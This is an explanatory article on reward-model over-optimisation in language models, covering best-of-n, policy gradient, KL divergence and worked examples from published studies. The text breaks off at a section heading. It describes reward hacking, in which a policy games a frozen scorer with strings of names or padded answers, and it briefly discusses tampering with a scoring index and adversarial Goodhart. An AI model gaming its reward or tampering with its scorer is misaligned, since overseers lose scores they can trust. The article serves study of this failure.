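# Over-optimising a language model against a frozen scorer: when a higher score stops meaning better output

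## What it means to tune a language model against a frozen scorer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. Training on large bodies of text makes it fluent, but fluent text can still be unhelpful or false. Developers therefore often write or train a second program that scores each output, then adjust the model, or pick among its outputs, to raise the score. The score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a reader finds the answer useful. The score and the quality of the answers tend to rise together at first, but past some point the score can keep rising while the answers get worse. Machine-learning researchers call this over-optimisation.

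### The policy, the scorer and the true reward

Suppose a town council wants short summaries of the 40,000 documents in its minutes. Nobody has time to grade the summaries by hand, so the developer uses the council's search engine as the grader. Each summary is entered as a query, and its score is 1 divided by the source document's rank in the results, or 0 if the document ranks below tenth.

The idea is sensible in that it rewards specific detail. "The council discussed local matters" scores 0 because it matches thousands of documents. "The council refused 40 houses on Mill Lane because of flood risk" might put the right minutes second, behind those of a later meeting about the same site, and score 1/2. But "Mill Lane 22/0417 Ashworth Hobbs culvert", a string of names with a file number, puts the right minutes first and scores 1, even though it doesn't tell a resident what the council decided.

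The language model in this example is the *policy*, which gives a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model from before tuning, called the *reference policy*. The search engine and the rule that turns a rank into a number together form the *frozen scorer*, which nobody updates while the policy changes. The number it produces is the *proxy score*. The *true reward* is how well a summary serves the residents, whether or not anyone can measure that.

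Much of the research concerns another kind of scorer, the *reward model*, which is itself a trained neural network. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built several to score summaries of Reddit posts. They showed people two summaries of the same post and recorded which one each person preferred. Such records are called *preference data*, and the team released more than 64,000. They then gave a language model an output that produces a single number, r, and trained the model so that r(A) − r(B) gives the log odds that a person prefers summary A to summary B.

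Their larger reward model agreed with the human labellers about as often as the labellers agreed with each other, but it still had flaws. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the writers are not asking for advice. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the worsened version higher about two times in three, and the larger one, with 6.7 billion, did so about one time in four.

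A frozen scorer stays fixed during a stretch of optimisation, though developers may well replace it afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure so that they could collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model between rounds. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a theoretical comparison of optimisation methods, distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from "co-adaptation", in which the developers revise the evaluator in response to what the policy does.

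### Two ways of applying pressure

*Best-of-n* leaves the model's parameters alone. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It is crude, and the cost recurs with every prompt, but it works surprisingly well. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the case of WebGPT, a question-answering model with access to a web browser, where best-of-64 beat the version that OpenAI had tuned by reinforcement learning. (Part of the reason may be that 64 attempts can browse many more websites than one.)

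Reinforcement learning changes the parameters themselves. In its basic form, *policy gradient*, the developer draws a batch of outputs from the current policy, scores them, and nudges the parameters so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. In symbols, each output y to a prompt x contributes

(score of y − average score) × ∇ log p(y | x)

to the update, where p(y | x) is the policy's probability for y and ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Say the summariser produces eight summaries of one set of minutes: four vague ones that score 0, three useful ones that score 1/2, and one string of names that scores 1. The average is 0.31. The useful summaries each get a push of 0.19 and the string of names gets a push of 0.69. The next batch comes from the altered policy, which produces strings of names a little more often, and so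 the pushes accumulate.

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient algorithm that restrains how far each update can move the policy. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a later variant that compares each score with the average score of a group of outputs to the same prompt, as in the example above. It therefore does not need the separate network that PPO trains to predict scores.

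Neither method needs a model that represents the search engine or its weaknesses. Wahi points out that keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate probability on whatever the scorer gets wrong.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

To compare a little optimisation with a lot, researchers need a scale, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the tuned policy and the reference policy. If p(y) is the tuned policy's probability for output y and q(y) is the reference policy's, then

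KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the tuned policy favours outputs that the reference policy rarely produced.

An example that counts only two kinds of output, readable summaries and strings of names, shows how large a nat is. The reference policy writes a string of names 1% of the time, and the tuned policy does so 50% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.5 · log(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.50/0.99), or 1.96 − 0.34 = 1.61 nats. A policy that wrote only strings of names, in the same relative proportions as before, would have a divergence of log 100 = 4.6 nats. In general, restricting a policy to a set of outputs that the reference policy produces once in k draws, again keeping their relative proportions, gives a KL divergence of log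 k nats.

For best-of-n, researchers have a formula that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy can be calculated from the outputs' ranks by proxy score. Each possible output has a position u between 0 (lowest score) and 1 (highest), scaled so that a single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n draws, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.64 nats for four draws, 1.84 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Best-of-n therefore needs many draws to move far from the reference policy. OpenAI described 10 nats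 as roughly how far reinforcement learning had moved the policy in its summarisation work before the true objective began to fall.

Stiennon and colleagues stated the formula in a footnote, and for some years others treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy's distance from the original model approaches but never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The argument from ranks fails here because it requires a continuous scale, and this model has only two outputs.

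How much this matters depends on the task. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is close to exact when n²δ is small. Any one wording of a forty-word summary is normally rare enough for moderate n, but yes-or-no verdicts are too common. At n = 60,000, the bound guarantees a small error only if every possible output is rarer than one in several billion.

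Reinforcement learning has no such shortcut, so the developer estimates the divergence by sampling outputs from the tuned policy, computing the log-probability of each under both policies and averaging the difference. Developers keep the reference policy partly for this calculation and partly because they commonly subtract a *KL penalty*, proportional to the divergence, from the proxy score during training. The policy that maximises the average proxy score minus the penalty is the *tilted policy*, which multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of lambda times its proxy score, then rescales the results to sum to one. A weaker penalty means a larger lambda.

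KL divergence measures, in nats, how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is a fair way to compare amounts of optimisation within one method, but it can mislead when the methods differ. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. They also note that a policy can drift in directions that don't affect any score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

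### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The general worry is older than language models. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, each choosing the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", building on a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin from the year before.

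The analogy is imperfect. Part of Goodhart's explanation is that people who are subject to a target change their behaviour to meet it. Nobody in the council example responds to anything, and selection by score does all the work. Suppose the reference policy writes a vague summary 60% of the time, a useful one 39% of the time and a string of names 1% of the time, with scores of 0, 1/2 and 1 as before. Best-of-n then returns the following:

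| n | Vague | Useful | String of names | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 83.1% | 3.9% | 0.45 |
| 8 | 1.7% | 90.6% | 7.7% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.0% | 85.1% | 14.9% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. The true reward, taken here as the share of useful summaries, peaks at eight draws and then falls to almost nothing. *Over-optimisation* is the stretch after the peak, when the proxy score rises while the true reward falls, and the peak is the *turning point*. The invented numbers guarantee this turn. If the string of names had scored 1/4 instead of 1, more draws would only have raised the true reward.

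With a real model, we can't look up the true reward in a table, and asking people at every step is costly. Gao and colleagues instead used a *gold scorer*, a large reward model that stands in for the human judges while the policy trains against a smaller one. Their gold scores rose and then fell in the same way.

### Problems that look similar

A proxy score can be wrong without doing any harm. Adding 5 to every score in the council example doesn't change which summaries best-of-n returns, and it doesn't affect policy gradient either, because policy gradient subtracts the average score. Reward models have an arbitrary offset like this because their training uses only differences between scores. Stiennon and colleagues set the offset so that the human-written summaries scored zero on average, and Gao and colleagues did the same for the untuned policy's outputs. Best-of-n also makes the same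 choice under any distortion that preserves the order of the outputs, but reinforcement learning maximises an average, so stretching the top of the scale can change which policy scores highest. Because a proxy can be *miscalibrated* in these ways, a gap between proxy score and true reward proves little about over-optimisation by itself. A clearer sign is the two moving in opposite directions as optimisation proceeds.

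*Overfitting* is a failure to generalise to new prompts. A summariser tuned on 500 sets of minutes might find phrases that retrieve only those 500. Its proxy score would then drop on other minutes, and a developer who had set some aside would notice. By contrast, strings of names get an equally high proxy score on minutes that were not used in tuning, and their true reward is low even on minutes that were. Testing on held-out data therefore does not reveal the problem unless someone also measures quality in another way. Gao and colleagues note that the two problems are related, since overfitting can be treated as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

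*Tampering* means interfering with the scoring program. A summariser that could edit files might rewrite the search index so that its own document always came first, and the resulting number would no longer come from the scorer that the developer froze. Restricting access is the remedy for tampering, but it would not help with a string of names, because there the search engine works as its designers intended. Gao and colleagues discuss a related case, "adversarial Goodhart", in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They judged their 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that the regularities they had measured might break down once models were strong enough.

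## Why raising the score selects for the scorer's errors

### Ordinary noise wastes effort but does no harm

Imagine a scorer that is right on average but imprecise. An output has a true reward X, and its proxy score is X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with how good the output is. Some outputs score highly because they are good and others because the error happened to favour them, so a developer who keeps the highest scores gets a mixture of the two. (The winner of an auction has the same problem, since the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most.)

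If X and Z both follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, the mixture has an exact formula. Gao and colleagues give the expected true reward of an output with proxy score s as

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. Suppose both averages are 0 and both variances are 1. The fraction is then 1/2, so an output that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. The best of 16 draws scores 2.5 on average and is really worth 1.25. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and is worth 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is an illusion, but the other half is real, however many draws the developer takes. A noisier scorer, with an error variance of 4, leaves only a fifth of the gain. That is a poor return on the effort, but the true reward still never turns down.

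Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the fall in their gold scores must have another cause, either errors with a different distribution or a different kind of failure. Errors with a different distribution can cause such a fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true reward's, so that extremely large errors are more common than extremely good outputs, score and true reward become negatively correlated among the top scores.

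### Four types of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail into four types, and answer length can illustrate all of them. Suppose people compared answers of 50 to 300 words and tended to prefer the longer ones. A reward model trained on their choices would give longer answers higher scores.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of noise. An answer's length reflects both how much it covers and how wordy the writer is. The longest answers in a batch cover more than average, but less than their length suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this type unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

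*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the proxy worked. The reward model scores a 3,000-word answer by the rule that held up to 300 words, although nobody compared answers that long. That rule may be too simple, such as a straight line where the real relationship flattens and then falls. Or it may be correct within its range but fail beyond it because conditions change, as they would if the app that displays the answers cut them off after 500 words. The length example comes from Gao and colleagues, who had seen optimised policies in other experiments write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

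*Causal* Goodhart depends on the difference between finding a high-scoring output and making one. Perhaps the long answers were better because well-informed writers had more to say. Picking long answers would then find better ones, but telling a writer to add 200 words would not improve an answer, because the writer would know no more than before. Best-of-n only picks from outputs the model has already produced, but reinforcement learning is harder to classify. All outputs share the same parameters, so raising the probability of some long answers may also make the model write longer answers in general. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their experiments, with some of the optimisation increasing length without improving quality.

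*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, a freelance writer paid by the word will pad. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A language model would fit this type if it had a goal of its own and padded its answers to exploit the reward model, but not if it padded only because padding scored well in training.

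The types often occur together. Gao and colleagues expected the extremal type to be the main cause of the fall in their gold scores. Wahi points out that, despite its name, this type can occur without optimisation pushing the policy towards unfamiliar outputs. A scorer can be badly wrong about outputs that the reference policy already produces, and optimisation then only has to make those outputs more common.

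### A peak with only three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example of this that can be calculated by hand. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Gans doesn't name them, but they could be a thorough answer, a thin one and a padded one. The proxy score is 60% true reward and 40% an irrelevant feature, which could be length.

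| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Irrelevant feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Thin | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Padded | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This is a good scorer by ordinary standards. It correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy. Its only errors are in pairs that include the padded answer, which appears one time in fifty and scores just 0.02 more than the thorough one.

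As lambda increases, the tilted policy changes as follows:

| Lambda | Thorough | Thin | Padded | Average proxy score | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 20 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 29 | 91.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
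| 200 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| No limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The true reward peaks near lambda = 29 and falls back to its starting value near lambda = 121. The scorer's accuracy on each individual answer is the same at the end as at the start.

The gaps between the scores determine when each change happens. The thorough answer scores 0.14 more than the thin one, so the ratio of their probabilities grows by exp(0.14 · lambda). The padded answer scores only 0.02 more than the thorough one, so that ratio grows by exp(0.02 · lambda). At lambda = 20 the two factors are 16 and 1.5. Early optimisation therefore mostly removes thin answers, which is a real improvement. By lambda = 50 hardly any thin answers remain, and further optimisation mainly replaces thorough answers with padded ones, which the scorer wrongly ranks higher. After the true reward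 peaks, it loses more than half its value while the proxy score gains another 0.02.

### The covariance rule

The same calculation works for any number of outputs. Let q(y) be the reference policy's probability for output y, r(y) its proxy score and t(y) its true reward. The tilted policy is

p(y) = q(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives log p(y) = log q(y) + λ · r(y) − log Z. As lambda increases, the term λ · r(y) grows at the rate r(y), and log Z grows at the rate r̄, the average proxy score under the current tilted policy. So log p(y) changes at the rate r(y) − r̄. Outputs that score above the current average gain probability and the rest lose it.

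The average true reward is the sum of p(y) · t(y) over all outputs. Its rate of change is therefore

Σ p(y) · t(y) · (r(y) − r̄) = Cov(t, r)

which is the covariance of true reward and proxy score under the current policy. It is positive when the higher-scoring outputs tend to be the better ones and negative when they tend to be worse. The turning point is where it falls through zero. Putting r in place of t gives the rate of change of the proxy score, which is the variance of r. A variance is never negative, so the proxy score keeps rising until every output that remains has the same score.

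In the three-answer example, the covariance starts at 0.0097, reaches zero near lambda = 29 and is −0.0018 at lambda = 100. The starting value corresponds to a correlation of 0.88, which most developers would consider good for a reward model. But a check on the reference policy's outputs measures the covariance only at lambda = 0, so it shows only whether the first small step will help. Each step changes the mix of outputs, which changes the covariance that determines whether the next step will help.

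Best-of-n obeys a similar rule. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) treats n as continuous and derives an equation for the turning point. The equation is equivalent to the condition that true reward has zero covariance with log u among the outputs that best-of-n returns, where u is again an output's position in the ranking by proxy score.

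### How often the curve can turn

Nothing so far prevents the covariance from crossing zero several times. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem according to which the true reward turns at most once. It concerns methods with a single dial, such as n in best-of-n or lambda in the tilted policy, and it has these conditions:

- Every output has its own proxy score, which the developer can convert to a position between 0 and 1.
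- Turning up the dial shifts probability towards higher scores, in the strict sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises all the way along the scale.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to the dial is continuous and also rises with the score.
- The true reward is bounded and non-negative.

The average true reward then rises throughout, falls throughout, or has a single peak or a single trough. Khalaf and colleagues sort these possibilities into four regimes by how the true reward changes as the score increases at each end of the proxy scale.

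| Regime | True reward at the bottom of the scale | True reward at the top | Effect of more optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises | Rises | Helps throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Helps, then harms |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Harms, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Harms throughout |

They also deliberately produced the reward-hacking regime. They took 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, and set the proxy score equal to the true reward for all but the top-scoring responses. Among those, they made the true reward fall as the proxy rose. As n increased, the true reward of best-of-n rose and then fell.

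The theorem is too broad as stated, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs in the lower half of the proxy scale, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from the 99th to the 99.99th percentile, and 0 above that. The average true reward of best-of-n is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.9999ⁿ − 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.51 for one draw, 0.08 for seven, 0.94 for 500 and almost zero for 100,000. The curve has a trough and then a peak, even though the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

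For best-of-n and the tilted policy, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That seems reasonable for a scorer that is accurate on ordinary outputs and inaccurate on extreme ones. But it is an assumption about the scorer, and a developer who has seen quality dip and recover should not count on the recovery lasting.

The table of regimes can also mislead for best-of-n, which starts from one draw rather than the bottom of the proxy scale. Suppose the true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest fifth of the proxy scale, then falls steadily back to 0. By the table, this is reward hacking, with a gain before the loss. But the average true reward is 0.5 for one draw and 0.4 for the higher-scoring of two, so even the first extra draw lowers it.

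The theorem describes reinforcement learning in practice less closely, because the policies a real training run passes through need not lie on the path produced by varying lambda, even if the run would end at a tilted policy.

### Which errors matter

Every scorer makes errors, so a useful account has to separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Khalaf and colleagues cite two earlier starting points for a definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) starts from how true performance behaves, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) starts from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

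A strict standard would call a scorer safe only if no change of policy could raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward, but almost no scorer would meet it. Even a scorer that ranks every output correctly can fail. For example, three outputs might have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that produces the worst output half the time and the best output half the time averages 0.5 on both measures. Switching to a policy that produces the middle output 90% of the time and the worst output 10% of the time raises the average proxy score to 0.81 but lowers the average true reward to 0.45.

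But neither best-of-n nor tilting would ever make that switch. When higher-scoring outputs are always better, the covariance of score and true reward can't be negative under any mix of outputs, so the true reward can't fall as lambda increases. With these methods, the true reward can peak and then fall only if the scorer ranks at least one pair of outputs the wrong way round. A high correlation between score and true reward under the reference policy doesn't rule out a fall. In the three-answer example the correlation was 0.88, and enough optimisation still took the true reward well below its starting value.

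Whether a ranking error does damage also depends on how the optimiser finds its way to it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work this out for policy gradient. They simplify a good deal: there is one prompt and a finite list of outputs, the policy is a linear model, and training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Each output has a *logit*, a number whose exponential is proportional to the output's probability. In the simplest case, where the outputs have no features in common, the logit of y grows at the rate

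p(y) · (r(y) − r̄)

Unlike tilting, policy gradient scales each output's update by its probability p(y), so the probability of a common output changes much faster than that of a rare output with a better score.

In the earlier example of the council's summariser, vague summaries (60% of outputs) scored 0, useful ones (39%) scored 1/2 and strings of names (1%) scored 1, an average of 0.205. The logit of the useful summaries therefore grows at 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115, and that of the strings of names at 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008. Because the logit of the useful summaries grows about fourteen times as fast, they come to make up most of the policy's outputs first, and the logit of the strings of names then has a large gap to close.

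The delay is helpful here because the high score for strings of names is a mistake, but it would be harmful if the rare output really were the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall around mediocre outputs for an arbitrarily long time. They conclude that a scorer can speed up the rise in true reward by wrongly giving a common, mediocre output a low score, and they call such errors *beneficial*. In the council example, cutting the score of the 39% output to 0 lowers the average to 0.01, so the 1% output is the only one that scores above average and the only one whose logit grows.

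They call two other kinds *benign*. One is an error that leaves an output's score below the average at the start of training. If the search engine gave vague summaries 0.1 instead of 0, they would still score below average and would generally still lose probability. (The exception is an output that deserved the top score, since pushing that one down does matter.)

The other kind of benign error is on an output that is very rare under the initial policy, but the guarantee that it is benign holds only for a limited training time. Shang and colleagues compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward. They prove that the two stay close if the affected outputs are rare enough at the start, with a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the error is 1, the feature vectors have length 1 and the two policies must not differ by more than 1% in the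 probability they give to any set of outputs. The bound then requires a starting probability below about one in a million for a training time of 1 (the learning rate times the number of steps), and below one in 24 billion for a training time of 2. The bound is cautious, and real training may tolerate far more, but it doesn't justify ignoring a rare error in a long run. The padded answer in Gans's example started with a probability of one in fifty.

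*Harmful* errors include giving a bad output the highest score. Giving a bad output a merely decent score is also harmful, because training can make that output more likely for a while, which slows improvement.

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons it gets right, which treats every mistake as equally serious. Shang and colleagues built versions of this measure that account for how much harm a mistake would do under policy gradient. Across several datasets and three families of language models (Llama, OLMo and Qwen), the new measures usually correlated better with performance after tuning, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. They also found that giving partial credit for partly correct answers can backfire when the initial policy is much more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

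### The same scorer under different optimisers

Wahi's comparison of optimisation methods includes an example with five outputs, a to e, and two faulty scorers. Scorer A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Scorer B's worst error is on a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the reference policy produces.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
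| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi applies tilting, best-of-n and a stand-in for prompt rewriting to each scorer. The stand-in can move probability only in one fixed direction (towards e or towards a) and only up to a limit. The average true reward starts at 0.309.

| Method | With scorer A | With scorer B |
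|---|---|---|
| Tilting, up to lambda = 20 | Peaks at 0.666, ends at 0.398 | Ends at 0.095 |
| Best-of-n, with n growing | Peaks at 0.680 (n = 8), approaches 0.100 | Approaches 0 |
| Prompt stand-in, at its limit | Ends at 0.603 | Ends at 0.042 |

With scorer A, the restricted method performs best by a wide margin because it can't concentrate on e alone and so retains plenty of c. With scorer B, the restriction doesn't help, because the worthless output is so common that even modest optimisation makes it dominate. A developer who tested only scorer A might conclude that changing the prompt is safer than changing the weights, which is false for scorer B.

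The exact endpoints mean little, because Wahi chose the numbers and the stopping places, ran no language models, and does not claim that real prompts behave like the stand-in. Tilting would have ended lower with scorer B if lambda had gone beyond 20. But the difference in how the two faults would appear in testing does carry over. With scorer B, best-of-2 already lowers the true reward from 0.309 to 0.179, so even a small trial with an independent measure of quality would reveal the problem. With scorer A, the same trial would show steady improvement up to eight draws.

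## The curve measured with a model standing in for human judgement

The turning point in the examples so far depended on invented numbers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured where it occurs with trained reward models, using another model, the gold scorer, in place of human judges. Later studies still start from the curves they fitted.

### A reward model in place of people

Neighbouring points on the curve often differ only slightly in quality, so people would have to compare a great many answers to tell them apart, and fitting a formula takes many points. Gao and colleagues gave the job to a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. The experiment ran as follows:

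1. The policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of written instructions.
2. The gold scorer labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing.
4. They froze one of these proxies, optimised a policy against it (usually one with 1.2 billion parameters) and recorded both scores along the way.

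The researchers optimised by best-of-n or by PPO. For PPO, they set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs. In that set, the penalty widened the gap between the two scores without measurably improving the gold score at a given KL. All the models were versions of GPT-3, and the policies had already learned to imitate human-written answers. They scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold score of 0.5 is half a standard deviation above the untuned policy's average.

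Repeating best-of-n many times is wasteful because each trial discards all but one answer. OpenAI describes a better estimate, which Gao and colleagues used. It takes one large pool of N answers to a prompt, considers every possible set of n answers from that pool, and averages the gold score of the answer with the highest proxy score in each set. If an answer has rank k by proxy score, counting from the worst, it wins in C(k − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible sets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. These fractions are the weights for averaging the gold scores. With a pool of four and n = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The same pool works for every n up to N.

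One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose these answers:

| Draws | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
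| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold scores jump about because they come from a single question. The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The usual answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold scorer rated the pothole answer higher. "True reward" in this experiment means the larger model's score, and a person might well disagree with it.

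### A formula for each method

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. With R for the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy reward model.

One reason to use d, the square root of the KL divergence, is that the proxy score rises linearly with it in a simple case. Suppose the proxy scores of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average score by λσ² and leaves the spread unchanged, and the KL divergence is λ²σ²/2. The proxy score therefore rises by √2 · σ · d. In the earlier example of a noisy but harmless scorer, the true reward and the error each have a variance of 1, so σ is √2. The proxy score then rises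 by 2d and the true reward by d, and β in the best-of-n formula would be zero. A positive β measures how sharply the gold score bends away from a straight line.

The turning points follow from the slopes. For best-of-n the slope of R is α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/(2β)

and the peak has a height of α²/(4β). (The paper's appendix labels a plot of maximum gold scores with α/(2β), but that expression gives the position of the peak, not its height.) The gain is back to zero when α − βd = 0, at d = α/β. That is twice the distance of the peak, and since KL is the square of d, it is four times the KL.

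For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, or

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the gain is βd. It falls back to zero when log d = α/β. At that point, d is e (about 2.72) times its value at the peak, and the KL is e² (about 7.4) times its value there.

If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, then the gain divided by the peak gain is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of α and β.

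| KL as a multiple of the peak KL | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 75% | 85% |
| 1/2 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so stopping early loses little of the gain. If best-of-n peaked at 6 nats, which takes about 1,100 draws, a developer who stopped at 3 nats would need only 54 draws and still get 91% of the gain.

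The formula for reinforcement learning is a poor guide to the first few updates, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope but predicted the later part of the curve much worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which needs a third constant. The best fits had a small γ, and for small γ the term d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the power law gave nearly the same curve as the original formula. They kept the logarithm.

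### Predicting beyond the data

A formula chosen after seeing the data will usually fit that data, so predicting new results is a harder test. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula before they had any results beyond n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. This is good evidence, though the sixtyfold increase in n only raised d, the variable in the formula, from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the low-KL part of each run and compared it with the rest, but they claim to have predicted results in advance only for best-of-n.

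The formulas that worked for the gold score were less successful for the proxy score, giving values that were too low at large KL. The proxy score looks almost straight when plotted against d, but a straight line also fitted it badly. This is awkward for developers, who already have the proxy score but need some gold scores to fit these formulas before they can use them to find a turning point.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

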